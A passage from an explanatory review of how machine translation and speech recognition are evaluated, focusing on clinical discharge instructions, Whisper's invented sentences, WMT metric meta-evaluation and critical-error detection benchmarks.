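| Somali, AI | 2.59 | 2.43 | 92 | 97.1 | over 99 |
| Somali, professional | 4.45 | 4.47 | 13 | 32.4 | 45 |

In Spanish, the mean severity scores of the AI and professional translations differ by only 0.03, but the AI's faulty sections are spread over twice as many instructions. The AI's share of affected instructions is close to the 26 per cent expected if faulty sections occurred independently of one another, while the professionals' share is less than half of that.

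The difference between 23.5 and 11.8 per cent is not statistically significant (P = .22). The test uses only the instructions where one version had an impactful error and the other didn't. The P value implies that there were six of these, five with the error in the AI's version and one with it in the professional's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. If the observed rates were the true ones, a study would need about 100 instructions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 34 instructions here are too few to tell whether the AI is no worse than the professionals in Spanish or puts twice as many patients at risk.

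The only significant difference in Spanish was in fluency, where the AI averaged 3.82 and the professionals 4.20. A hospital that averaged all four scores would therefore have rated the AI lower mainly because of its fluency.

In Chinese, the AI made impactful errors, which could affect a patient's care, in 52 per cent of sections and 88 per cent of instructions. Here the means also indicate a problem, since the AI's severity score is 0.9 points below the professionals'. The mean adequacy score is a weaker sign of this, because 4.23 out of 5 looks respectable.

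The professionals' results also show why a hospital needs human translations for comparison. Their Chinese translations had the highest mean adequacy in the table, but 59 per cent of the instructions contained an impactful error. Strict scoring may account for some of these errors. Martos and colleagues advise caution in comparing languages because different people scored each one.

### How much harm "noninferior" allows

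Martos and colleagues chose enough sections to detect a 0.2-point difference between mean scores. They called the AI noninferior, meaning not meaningfully worse, if the confidence interval ruled out a deficit of 0.2 points or more. The AI met this criterion for severity in Spanish.

A margin of 0.2 can allow a good deal of harm. Suppose an AI matches the professionals except that 5 per cent of its sections drop from 5 to 1, the score for errors that harm the patient. Its mean falls by 0.05 × 4, or exactly 0.2. With slightly fewer such errors, it would pass in a large enough study. At 4.35 sections per instruction, errors in 5 per cent of sections could mean that nearly 20 per cent of instructions contain one.

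*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate with professional translators, using a wider noninferiority margin of 0.5 points. Medical interpreters scored translations of 53 instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Both tools were noninferior on severity in all three languages, and the interpreters often mistook their output for a professional's. But when reviewers score whole instructions, a system could make one harmless instruction in eight harmful and lower its mean score by only 0.5 points.

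This study also compared how often clinically significant errors occurred and found no statistically significant difference. That is more reassuring than the means, but a sample of 53 instructions is too small to reliably detect anything but large differences. If professionals made such errors in 5 per cent of instructions, a simple comparison within one language would reliably detect a worse system only if its error rate were about 24 per cent or higher.

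In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) used MQM scores from 0 to 100 and treated differences of up to 5 points as equivalent. The scores for GPT-4o and professional translators differed by 1.6 points on 20 texts. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations, and reviewers preferred its version in 52 per cent of their ratings. These results suggest that GPT-4o is good at Spanish in general, but they are weak evidence about rare errors. If a system made a critical error in one instruction in 20, a sample of 20 would contain no critical errors about 36 per cent of the time.

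### Other tests of chat models

In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90 per cent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but were less accurate in Russian. Kong and colleagues found inaccuracies in some full sets of instructions but put the potential for clinical harm at 6 per cent or less.

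A small difference in accuracy per sentence can become a large difference in how many sets of instructions contain an error. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate for Translation*, a conference poster by Khoong about 50 real instructions, reported an accuracy in Chinese of 94.6 per cent for GPT and 89.5 per cent for Google Translate. At 6.5 sentences per set, and assuming errors are independent, GPT would make at least one mistake in 30 per cent of sets and Google Translate in 51 per cent. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, if the 2019 results are a guide.

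Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found that tools with similar average scores differed in how many potentially harmful errors they made. Professional translators scored each tool's translations of four instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50, differences that Wu and colleagues treat as not significant. But Copilot and Google Translate produced five potentially harmful errors, many involving abbreviations or explanations of a diagnosis, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. Each tool made only twelve translations, which is too few to prove that ChatGPT-4 is safe. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation in ten would still have about a 28 per cent chance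 of making none in twelve.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, 2026) used a better design for finding rare errors. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 randomly chosen instructions. The main result was the share of instructions that scored 3 or lower on any scale, so good scores elsewhere couldn't cancel out a bad one. Reviewers flagged one translation for its word for "concussion", but then decided the word was an acceptable regional variant. The mean severity score was 5.0. Even with no failures in 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

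In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate translations of 20 texts into six languages. ChatGPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. In Bengali, however, ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.6 and professionals 3.5. The main results also report severity as a mean rating, so the ChatGPT-4o and professional Bengali translations could still differ in how many dangerous errors they contain.

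Brewster and colleagues also had professional linguists correct ChatGPT-4o's output. Correcting a text took 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for translating it from scratch, and the corrected translations were rated as good or better in most languages. US rules already require a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential.

Most of this evidence relies on human scores and concerns models available in 2024. Current models probably make fewer errors. A study at the University of Colorado compared clinicians' judgements with automatic metrics, including BLEU and the similarity of sentence embeddings. Lammert (2026) reports in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that the automatic metrics and MQM often gave high scores where clinicians found errors in meaning. The automatic metrics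 frequently failed to detect wrong medication instructions, omitted advice on when to come back and reversed negations. One of the researchers gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food". Lammert's article supports the earlier findings about metrics but gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often they fail on hospital text.

### Invented sentences and word error rate

Speech recognition systems can make a kind of severe error that is less common in translation: they can add whole sentences that nobody said. The standard score for transcripts is the word error rate (WER):

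WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. A lower score is better. Every word counts equally, as in BLEU.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, on 13,140 short recordings of interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had said. For example, it correctly transcribed a speaker's sentence about a father who wanted to rescue a cat from a tree, then added "The others sat next to her and fondled her."

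The researchers classed 38 per cent of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. The invented text included violence, sexual remarks, illnesses nobody had mentioned and links to websites. Their definition of harm is broad and also covers "Thank you for watching!", which would seldom hurt anyone. But an invented illness could end up in a patient's records, or an invented crime in the transcript of a prison phone call.

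The sentence about the cat has 20 words and Whisper added nine, so the word error rate for that recording is 45 per cent. A transcript with nine slightly misheard words would get the same score. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can easily tell that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", whereas an invented sentence may contain nothing that looks wrong.

Pooling the recordings makes the error even harder to see. They contained about 189,000 words, so those nine words raise the overall WER by 0.005 percentage points. Ten invented words in each of the 187 recordings would raise the WER by one percentage point, the same as if Whisper had misheard one more word in every hundred.

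The overall rate also combines groups with different risks. Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the gap, because on average 41 per cent of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 per cent for the control group.

The true rates were probably higher. Koenecke and colleagues chose transcripts for manual review by running each recording through Whisper twice and looking for differences, because invented text usually changed between runs. This method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

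### Later speech systems

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, Whisper invented text for only 12 of them. They found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test couldn't show whether the other systems invent text on different recordings.

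*HALAS* (2026) is a dataset of errors from modern speech recognition models in which people marked invented text by hand. Every model produced some, at rates from 21.4 to 43.8 per cent on the dataset's audio. Some of it appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25 per cent, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen. WER identified invented text reliably only at scores of 200 per cent or more, when the insertions were extremely long.

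The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the recordings. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low rates for two speech models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, on one collection of speech but rates of up to 20 per cent on a noisier one. Software labelled the hallucinations by combining WER with a measure of meaning, so the labels are less certain than human ones.

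When nobody is speaking, the correct transcript is empty. Word error rate (WER) divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it is undefined for these recordings, and a test that reports only WER has to leave them out. Researchers instead count how often a system writes any text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3 per cent for Whisper large-v3. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tests three newer systems on a set of noise recordings and reports 25.2 per cent for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3 per cent for FunASR. Its own model, which is trained to recognise when the audio is uncertain, wrote text for 4.5 per cent.

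Attempts to repair Whisper give the clearest evidence that word error rate (WER) doesn't measure how often it invents text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut invented text on audio without speech by more than 80 per cent, while accuracy on speech stayed the same. The original and repaired versions would therefore have the same WER. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activations as it ran. This reduced how often large-v3 produced text for their recordings without speech from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent. It also made WER on speech slightly worse, so a developer who chose by WER alone would have kept the original.

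Some of the invented text is easy to remove because it is repetitive. In HALAS, each model's ten most common phrases accounted for 55 per cent of its invented text on average. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of such phrases so that software could find and delete them. A list can't catch a sentence that a system invents only once, such as the one about the girl and her cat.

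For those errors, someone has to judge what the transcript would lead a reader to believe. *WER is Unaware* (2025) does this for conversations with patients. Annotators compare what the patient said with the transcript and decide whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They score the transcript 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for one with significant impact, regardless of how many words are wrong.

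## How metrics are validated, and why rare errors hardly count

Judgements of harm have little influence on which metrics researchers trust, because researchers validate a metric mainly by checking how closely its scores agree with human quality ratings, a procedure called meta-evaluation. Rare critical errors barely change the average human rating, so a metric can miss them completely and still agree with those averages almost perfectly.

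### Measures of agreement

Researchers validate a metric at the system level by comparing each system's mean human score with its mean metric score. Suppose that annotators give three systems means of 90, 88 and 85, and a metric gives them 84, 85 and 80. The Pearson correlation is 0.83, where 1 means that the two sets of scores fit a rising straight line perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the annotators. It is 0.67 here because the metric reverses the first two systems but orders the other two pairs correctly.

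WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. In 2025 it used soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes into account how certain each comparison is, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, explain. For each pair, a statistical test of whether the first system is better gives one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's. A value near 0 is strong evidence for the first system, and a value near 1 is strong evidence for the second. The pair then counts as

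1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

If the human scores give 0.02 and the metric's scores give 0.40, the metric gets 0.62 for that pair, because it scores the right system higher but with much less certainty.

At the segment level, WMT compares different systems' translations of the same text. A metric gets a pair right if it orders the two translations as the annotators did, or if the annotators scored them equally and the metric's scores are close enough to count as a tie. WMT sets each metric's tie threshold to maximize its accuracy. Suppose annotators rate three translations of a prescription 90, 90 and 20, because the third has the wrong dose, and a metric scores them 84, 83 and 82.5. If differences under two points count as ties, the metric is right about the first two translations but wrong about both pairs that include the third, so its accuracy is 0.33.

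Segment accuracy counts every pair once, whether the human scores differ by 70 points or by one. If 0.5 per cent of translations contain a critical error, about 1 per cent of pairs include such a translation. A metric that got all of those pairs wrong would lose about one percentage point of accuracy. That could still affect a close ranking, since the top three metrics in 2025 were half a point apart.

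### A metric that ignores critical errors

At the level of systems, critical errors matter much less. Suppose that the ordinary quality of the systems varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the penalty annotators give for critical errors varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If each critical error costs 86 points, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 critical errors per 1,000 segments. The human score is ordinary quality minus the penalty. A metric that measures ordinary quality perfectly and ignores the penalty has a correlation with the human score of

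3 / √(3² + 0.1²) = 0.9994

The assumption of independence makes almost no difference, because the correlation would not fall below 0.9994 even if better systems tended to make more critical errors, or fewer. If both quantities are normally distributed, the metric ranks about 99 per cent of system pairs correctly. In a test of 20 systems, it would get about two of the 190 pairs wrong.

Suppose a second metric penalizes every critical error exactly as the annotators do, but its system scores contain some random error. Its correlation is 0.986 if this error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 0.949 if the standard deviation is one point. The second metric beats the first only if the standard deviation is below about 0.1 points. A developer who wants to win the ranking should therefore work first on how well the metric measures ordinary quality. The first metric's correlation would fall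 to 0.95 only if the penalty for critical errors varied about ten times as much between systems.

The same thing can happen to other useful checks. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* tested an AI evaluator with and without a step that looks for names and terms that change within a document. The step changed 10.1 per cent of segment scores but did not change the average ranking of systems. It also found fewer errors than its designers had hoped, so a better version might have had more effect.

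A metric also loses agreement with human ratings when it correctly penalizes an error that the annotators overlooked.

### Ranking good translations

Pooling translations of different texts can also inflate segment-level results. Some texts are harder to translate than others, so a metric can get a good correlation largely by separating easy texts from hard ones. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* on metrics from WMT's 2022 and 2023 tasks. They used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. The results below are for English into German. Good translations are those in which annotators marked no major error. GEMBA-MQM is a prompt that asks GPT-4 to list errors.

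| Metric | All translations pooled | Translations of the same text | Good translations of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.713 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.614 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.578 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEU | 0.193 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

Some of the fall in the last column is unavoidable, because good translations have similar human scores and many ties, which lowers the correlation of any metric. These translations also contain no major errors, so the test doesn't measure how well metrics detect dangerous errors. But it does show that a metric with a correlation of 0.7 can be a poor guide for choosing between several good translations.

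Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether metrics give near-maximum scores to translations in which annotators found no errors. These made up 19 to 63 per cent of the translations, depending on the dataset. Nine of the 15 metrics, including COMET and BLEU, did not score them close to the maximum. GEMBA-MQM was best at identifying them, but it also often gave perfect scores to GPT-4's own translations in which people had found errors. A hospital that wanted to publish only flawless translations could not safely rely on any of these metrics to select them, however well the metrics agreed with human scores overall.

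### Challenge sets

Researchers can avoid the problem of rarity by building a test set in which every item contains an error. ACES, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou released in 2022, covers 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs, from changed characters to mistakes that take world knowledge to notice. Each item has a source, a reference, a correct translation and an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the correct translation higher. A rare error, such as a wrong number, can therefore count as much as a common one.

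The same researchers tested the metrics from WMT's 2023 task and found no clear winner, although a version of xCOMET was alone in first place in that year's official ranking by correlation. They recommended combining different types of metric, and relying more on the source and less on word overlap with the reference. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because language models have since replaced many of the metrics tested.

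Lavie and colleagues report on four newer challenge sets from 2025. The one closest to critical errors, CoDrift, contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores. GAMBIT+ pairs masculine and feminine translations of job titles where the source doesn't specify gender, so both versions should get nearly the same score. All the metrics scored them differently, with an average gap that ranged from under 4 per cent for some to over 100 per cent for one. The other two sets tested unusual outputs, such as empty translations, and African languages, where even the best metrics agreed poorly with people.

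Like the pass rates in the Greek study, challenge set results show how often a metric ranks the better output higher, but not whether its penalty for an error is large enough to affect an average. Passing a challenge set also brings little reward, since the rules for WMT's 2026 scoring task exclude challenge sets from the official results.

### Catastrophic translations at WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 results show that evaluators can rank very differently when they are tested on detecting terrible translations instead of on overall agreement. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if its human score was below 10 out of 100. For each evaluator, they chose the cut-off that separated these translations from the rest with the highest F1. The last column below is the mean F1 over six target languages: Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Serbian, Estonian, Icelandic and Russian. The other two columns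 cover 14 language pairs.

| Evaluator | System-level agreement | Segment accuracy | F1 for catastrophic translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 48 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 49 |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 0.499 | 34 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 40 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 33 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 44 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.464 | 43 |
| Second human annotator | – | – | 58 |

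TASER-No-Ref, which uses OpenAI's o3 model without a reference, was among the best metrics at ranking systems but among the weaker at finding catastrophic translations. UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, had the lowest system-level agreement in the test but came sixth at finding catastrophic translations. COMETKiwi was also near the bottom in system-level agreement but came fourth at finding them. A developer who chose a metric by its system-level agreement would have rejected both UvA-MT and COMETKiwi.

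Many of these catastrophes were in the wrong language, dialect or script, which a reader would notice immediately, so the results may not apply to wrong doses. F1 is also hard to compare across languages. About 60 per cent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in the wrong variety, so labelling every translation as catastrophic would give an F1 of about 75 per cent. The automatic evaluators reached 76 to 84 per cent there, compared with 98 per cent for a second annotator. People agree far less about which translations are catastrophic when the language is correct. In Russian, the second annotator reached only 13 per cent, no better than a metric that used only the source text.

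The organisers included some deliberately limited metrics to test the meta-evaluation. One scores the translation without the source or a reference, so it cannot detect a wrong dose. Its segment accuracy was 0.494, slightly higher than that of GPT-4.1 or COMETKiwi. It compared less well at the system level, where it scored 0.572, but it still beat COMETKiwi.

The organisers were surprised by the strong results for chrF and YiSi-1, which matches words to the reference by similarity of meaning, because trained metrics had led in recent years. They suggest that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may explain the change. Developers had also trained some of the translation systems to raise their scores on metrics such as COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been trained this way, COMET's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770,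 about the same as BLEU's.

### How to compare lists of errors

An evaluator that marks errors, instead of only giving a score, should be easier to test on severe ones. WMT's 2025 task compared the evaluators' marks with human marks character by character, gave half credit when the severity differed, and calculated F1 over all the translations in each language pair. The best entry's F1 averaged 13.5 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for a second human annotator. But the human figure was 93.4 per cent for Maasai, where annotators often marked the whole segment, and 12.0 per cent for Japanese.

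Counting characters gives long errors more weight. A wrong digit is one character, so a 500-character paragraph in the wrong dialect counts as much as 500 wrong digits. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, argue that this is unsuitable because the severity of an error doesn't depend on its length. They compared other ways to match two marks. Suppose that an expert marks "15" as a wrong dose and an evaluator marks "15 milligrams":

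- Exact matching gives no credit, because the marks are different.
- Overlap matching gives full credit, because the marks share at least one character.
- Partial credit gives a recall of 1, because the evaluator covered the whole error, but a precision of 2/13, because only two of its 13 characters are wrong.

Researchers can then pool all the errors in the test set or calculate F1 for each translation and take the mean. This choice matters even more than the matching. A translation gets an F1 of 1 if neither the expert nor the evaluator marks an error. In one WMT test set, experts marked no errors in 77 per cent of translations, so an evaluator that never reported an error would get a mean F1 of 0.77 but a pooled F1 of 0.

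Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 evaluators using data from WMT 2025. Recall in the table is the pooled figure with partial credit.

| Evaluator | Recall (%) | Rank, exact, pooled | Rank, partial credit, pooled | Rank, WMT 2025 measure, pooled | Rank, partial credit, mean per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 31.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
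| AIP, second entry | 12.0 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 version | 5.8 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

The AutoLQA entry found the fewest errors of all 13 evaluators but came first when Perrella and colleagues averaged over translations. To confirm the cause, they randomly deleted some of the errors reported by four language models. The pooled F1 fell, as it should, but the mean per translation rose. Making the marks longer also raised scores under overlap matching, so an evaluator could score well by marking too much text. Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend combining partial credit with pooling.

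Human annotators scored higher on this measure than all four models on both English–German test sets. On the two Chinese sets, one model narrowly beat one of the two annotators. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The measure ignores severity, so missing an error that could cause an overdose lowers an evaluator's score as much as missing a comma error.

### The rules for 2026

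WMT (2026) adopted partial credit with pooling for its error-marking task and added severity weights of 1 for major errors and 0.25 for minor ones. The weights increase the influence of critical errors, but only moderately. Suppose annotators mark 800 minor errors and 200 major ones, ten of which are critical. An evaluator that missed all ten would lose 1 percentage point of recall without the weights and 2.5 points with them.

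The organisers also convert the marks into quality scores by deducting 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. A segment whose only error is a tenfold overdose gets 90 out of 100, the same as one with four clumsy phrases. The separate task of predicting quality scores still ranks metrics by their correlation with human ratings. Those ratings come from a new version of ESA, in which annotators see three translations at once. This could make a wrong dose easier to spot, because an annotator who sees 15 next to 1.5 has a reason to check the source.

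A new task asks evaluators to identify segments that are ready to publish without human correction. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and annotators marked no errors in it. Evaluators can't use a reference, so the task resembles a real decision more closely than correlation does. It ranks them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing:

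MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of error-free segments that the evaluator labels correctly, b the number of faulty ones it labels correctly, c the number of faulty ones it passes as error-free, and d the number of error-free ones it rejects. Suppose that half of 1,000 segments are error-free, and the evaluator's only mistakes are passing five segments that reverse a medical instruction. Its MCC is 0.99, the same as if the only errors in those five segments were misplaced commas.

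The result also depends on the cut-off an evaluator sets between error-free and faulty segments. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry that uses GPT-5.4 to score each segment. It shows two example systems that separate good segments from bad ones about equally well, but whose MCC responds differently when the cut-off moves. The human annotation method was new, so Garland and Berger couldn't know the best cut-off in advance. They therefore chose a system whose MCC stayed fairly stable, even if another had a higher peak on older data.

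### The case for correlation

Correlation with human scores is a sensible test for a metric meant to show which system is better overall. Most developers need to know this, and they can find out with relatively few ratings. If systems vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 600 ratings give each system's mean human score a standard error of 1.2, the measured means correlate at 0.93 with the true ones. Systems that are much better overall probably also make fewer critical errors, so a metric that identifies them can help prevent harm.

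Meta-evaluation also helps developers interpret differences between scores. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a BLEU difference of 3.0 points gives 80 per cent confidence that human ratings would also show a significant difference. For COMET, the figure is 1.7 points on a scale of 100. These thresholds are useful for judging general improvements, but the effect of rare errors falls far below them. In the earlier BLEU example, a system would have to drop "not" from roughly 200 of 1,000 sentences to lose 3 points.

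Ordinary test data contain too few critical errors for organisers to measure detection directly instead of relying on correlation. If 20 systems each translate 500 segments and one translation in 1,000 has a critical error, the test contains about ten critical errors. If a metric catches five of the ten, the standard error of its detection rate is 16 percentage points, so the organisers couldn't reliably distinguish it from a metric that catches seven.

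## Detecting critical errors one output at a time

Because ordinary test data contain so few critical errors, researchers have built separate datasets for detecting them. In critical-error detection, a model reads a source sentence and its translation, without a reference translation, and answers "critical error" or "none". Style doesn't count, so the model should judge a translated dosage instruction by whether the dose is right, however clumsy or elegant the wording.

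The best detectors agree almost perfectly with the labels on errors that researchers inserted on purpose, but they do much worse on errors that a translation system made itself. In ordinary use, critical errors are so rare that even a good detector's alarms are mostly false.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when errors are rare. In the development data from WMT's 2022 task, 951 of 17,280 translations contain a critical error, so a program that labelled every translation free of critical errors would be 94.5 per cent accurate.

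Researchers therefore mostly use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure WMT also chose for its 2026 test of publishable segments, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 translations contain a critical error:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 40 | 10 |
| No critical error | 20 | 930 |

The MCC is (40 × 930 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 50 × 950 × 940), or 0.71. Accuracy is 97 per cent, only two percentage points better than always answering "none". That strategy has an MCC of 0 by convention, because the formula would divide by zero.

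A real model came close to it. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a very small language model, LFM2-350M, on the WMT 2022 data. Its F1 was 0.96 for translations without a critical error but 0.02 for those with one, and its MCC was −0.01.

MCC also depends on how common the errors are. A detector that has a recall of 80 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound translations has an MCC of 0.79 if half of the translations contain an error, 0.73 if 5.5 per cent do, and only 0.24 if 0.2 per cent do. A detector with a high MCC on a benchmark full of errors may therefore have a much lower MCC in use if errors are rarer there.

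### Natural and inserted errors

Most research on English into German uses three datasets.

| Dataset | Training pairs | With a critical error (%) | Origin of the errors | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 8,000 | 28 | Machine translation | All labels |
| WMT 2022 | 155,511 | 5.7 | Inserted by software | Test set only |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 8,000 | 50 | Inserted by GPT-4o | Evaluation set only |

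The WMT 2021 data consist of Wikipedia comments and their machine translations. Three annotators judged each translation, and the majority decided its label. The errors occurred naturally, but 28 per cent is a very high error rate. The type of text may partly explain this, since Saadany and colleagues note that translations of text written by ordinary users had a high proportion of critical errors in the 2021 task.

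A year later, the organisers inserted the errors themselves. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) describes how they took translated news commentaries and added errors to about one translation in twenty with SMAUG, the method that Alves and colleagues had used to test metrics. In one published example, women's share of seats on European boards became their share on "US corporate boards". In another, indigenous peoples' share of the world's population changed from 5 to 0.7 per cent. SMAUG could add or remove negations only in English text, so the English–German data contain no reversed negations, and a high score on them is no evidence that a detector would notice a missing "not".

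In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) translated recent sentences from Stack Exchange forums and the British government's website into German with DeepL, a commercial system. They then had GPT-4o insert one error into half of the translations. The errors are split equally among wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed negations or sentiments, changed safety advice and added insults. Language models rechecked every label three times, and people then checked the 1,000 evaluation pairs. The researchers acknowledge that some of GPT-4o's errors may not resemble those of real translation systems.

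They also wrongly describe the WMT 2022 data for this task as noisy human annotations that reflect real-world variability. Software created the errors, and people checked only the 500 test pairs for each language pair.

Natural errors take more work to collect. Saadany and colleagues started with about 20,000 Arabic tweets already labelled by people for signs of depression or suicidal thoughts. They translated the tweets with Google Translate, ran a classifier on the English, and picked out those in which it no longer detected any such signs. Manual checks revealed about 2,200 mistranslations, about 800 of them critical.

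This method finds only errors that change the classifier's answer, but some of these errors are unlike any in the inserted data. One tweet meant "Oh brother. I want to commit suicide" but had no full stop, and Google Translate produced "My brother wants to commit suicide". Missing punctuation, missing vowel marks and other non-standard spelling led to about a fifth of the critical errors.

### How well language models do

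In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra and colleagues tested six language models from OpenAI and Meta on all three datasets. The simplest prompt asked for a one-word answer, ERR or NOT. Other versions added eight labelled examples, listed the types of critical error, or took a majority vote over three answers. They also fine-tuned (further trained) three of the models on 171,511 labelled pairs from the three datasets combined. For comparison, they tested encoders, which classify text but don't generate it, such as XLM-R, the network inside COMET.

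The table gives the MCC on each dataset's development or evaluation pairs. "Best" means the highest score on that dataset, so one row can include several models.

| Method | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Best language model, prompts only | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simplest prompt | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

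The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did best on WMT 2021, with an MCC of 0.51. Judging by its F1 scores of 0.65 for translations with errors and 0.85 for the rest, it flagged about 195 of the 300 critical errors (a recall of 65 per cent) and about 105 of the 700 sound translations (a false alarm rate of 15 per cent).

These models are no longer the best available. Newer ones probably do better, since in tests by Popov and colleagues, three of them combined found 82 per cent of the errors that an expert called severe.

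### Why the scores differ so much

The share of errors in each dataset doesn't explain the low scores on WMT 2021. At that dataset's error rate, a detector with 80 per cent recall and 2 per cent false alarms would have an MCC of 0.82, slightly higher than at the error rates of the other two.

For WMT 2022, fine-tuning seems to matter most, because it lets a model learn patterns produced by the software that inserted the errors. The organisers ran separate contests for systems trained on such errors and systems trained only on human quality ratings. For English into German, Zerva and colleagues report an MCC of 0.07 for a COMET-family baseline trained only on ratings and 0.86 for XLM-R trained on the inserted errors. The best entry with that training reached 0.96. WMT had warned that the task was easy for such systems and encouraged participants not to use the training data.

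Some of the inserted errors leave traces that a reader could spot without the source. One published example contains the phrase "current-account deficit surplus", and another has a stray comma where SMAUG removed the name of a central bank's governor. But systems can learn more than these surface traces. One team trained decision trees on the same data, using a COMET score and features such as sentence length and counts of word types, and reached only 0.22. The best system without access to inserted errors reached 0.56, so general training in translation quality helps detect them.

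GPT-4o reached 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe with the simplest prompt and no examples, so learned habits can't explain the results. GPT-4o also inserted the dataset's errors, which might have given it an advantage, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 with the same prompt. The errors are probably easy to recognise, because each faulty translation has one deliberate, serious change and the other translations are ordinary DeepL output. Natural data include many translations in between, such as a remark that comes out a little too harsh, and annotators have to decide whether each one is bad enough to count as a critical error.

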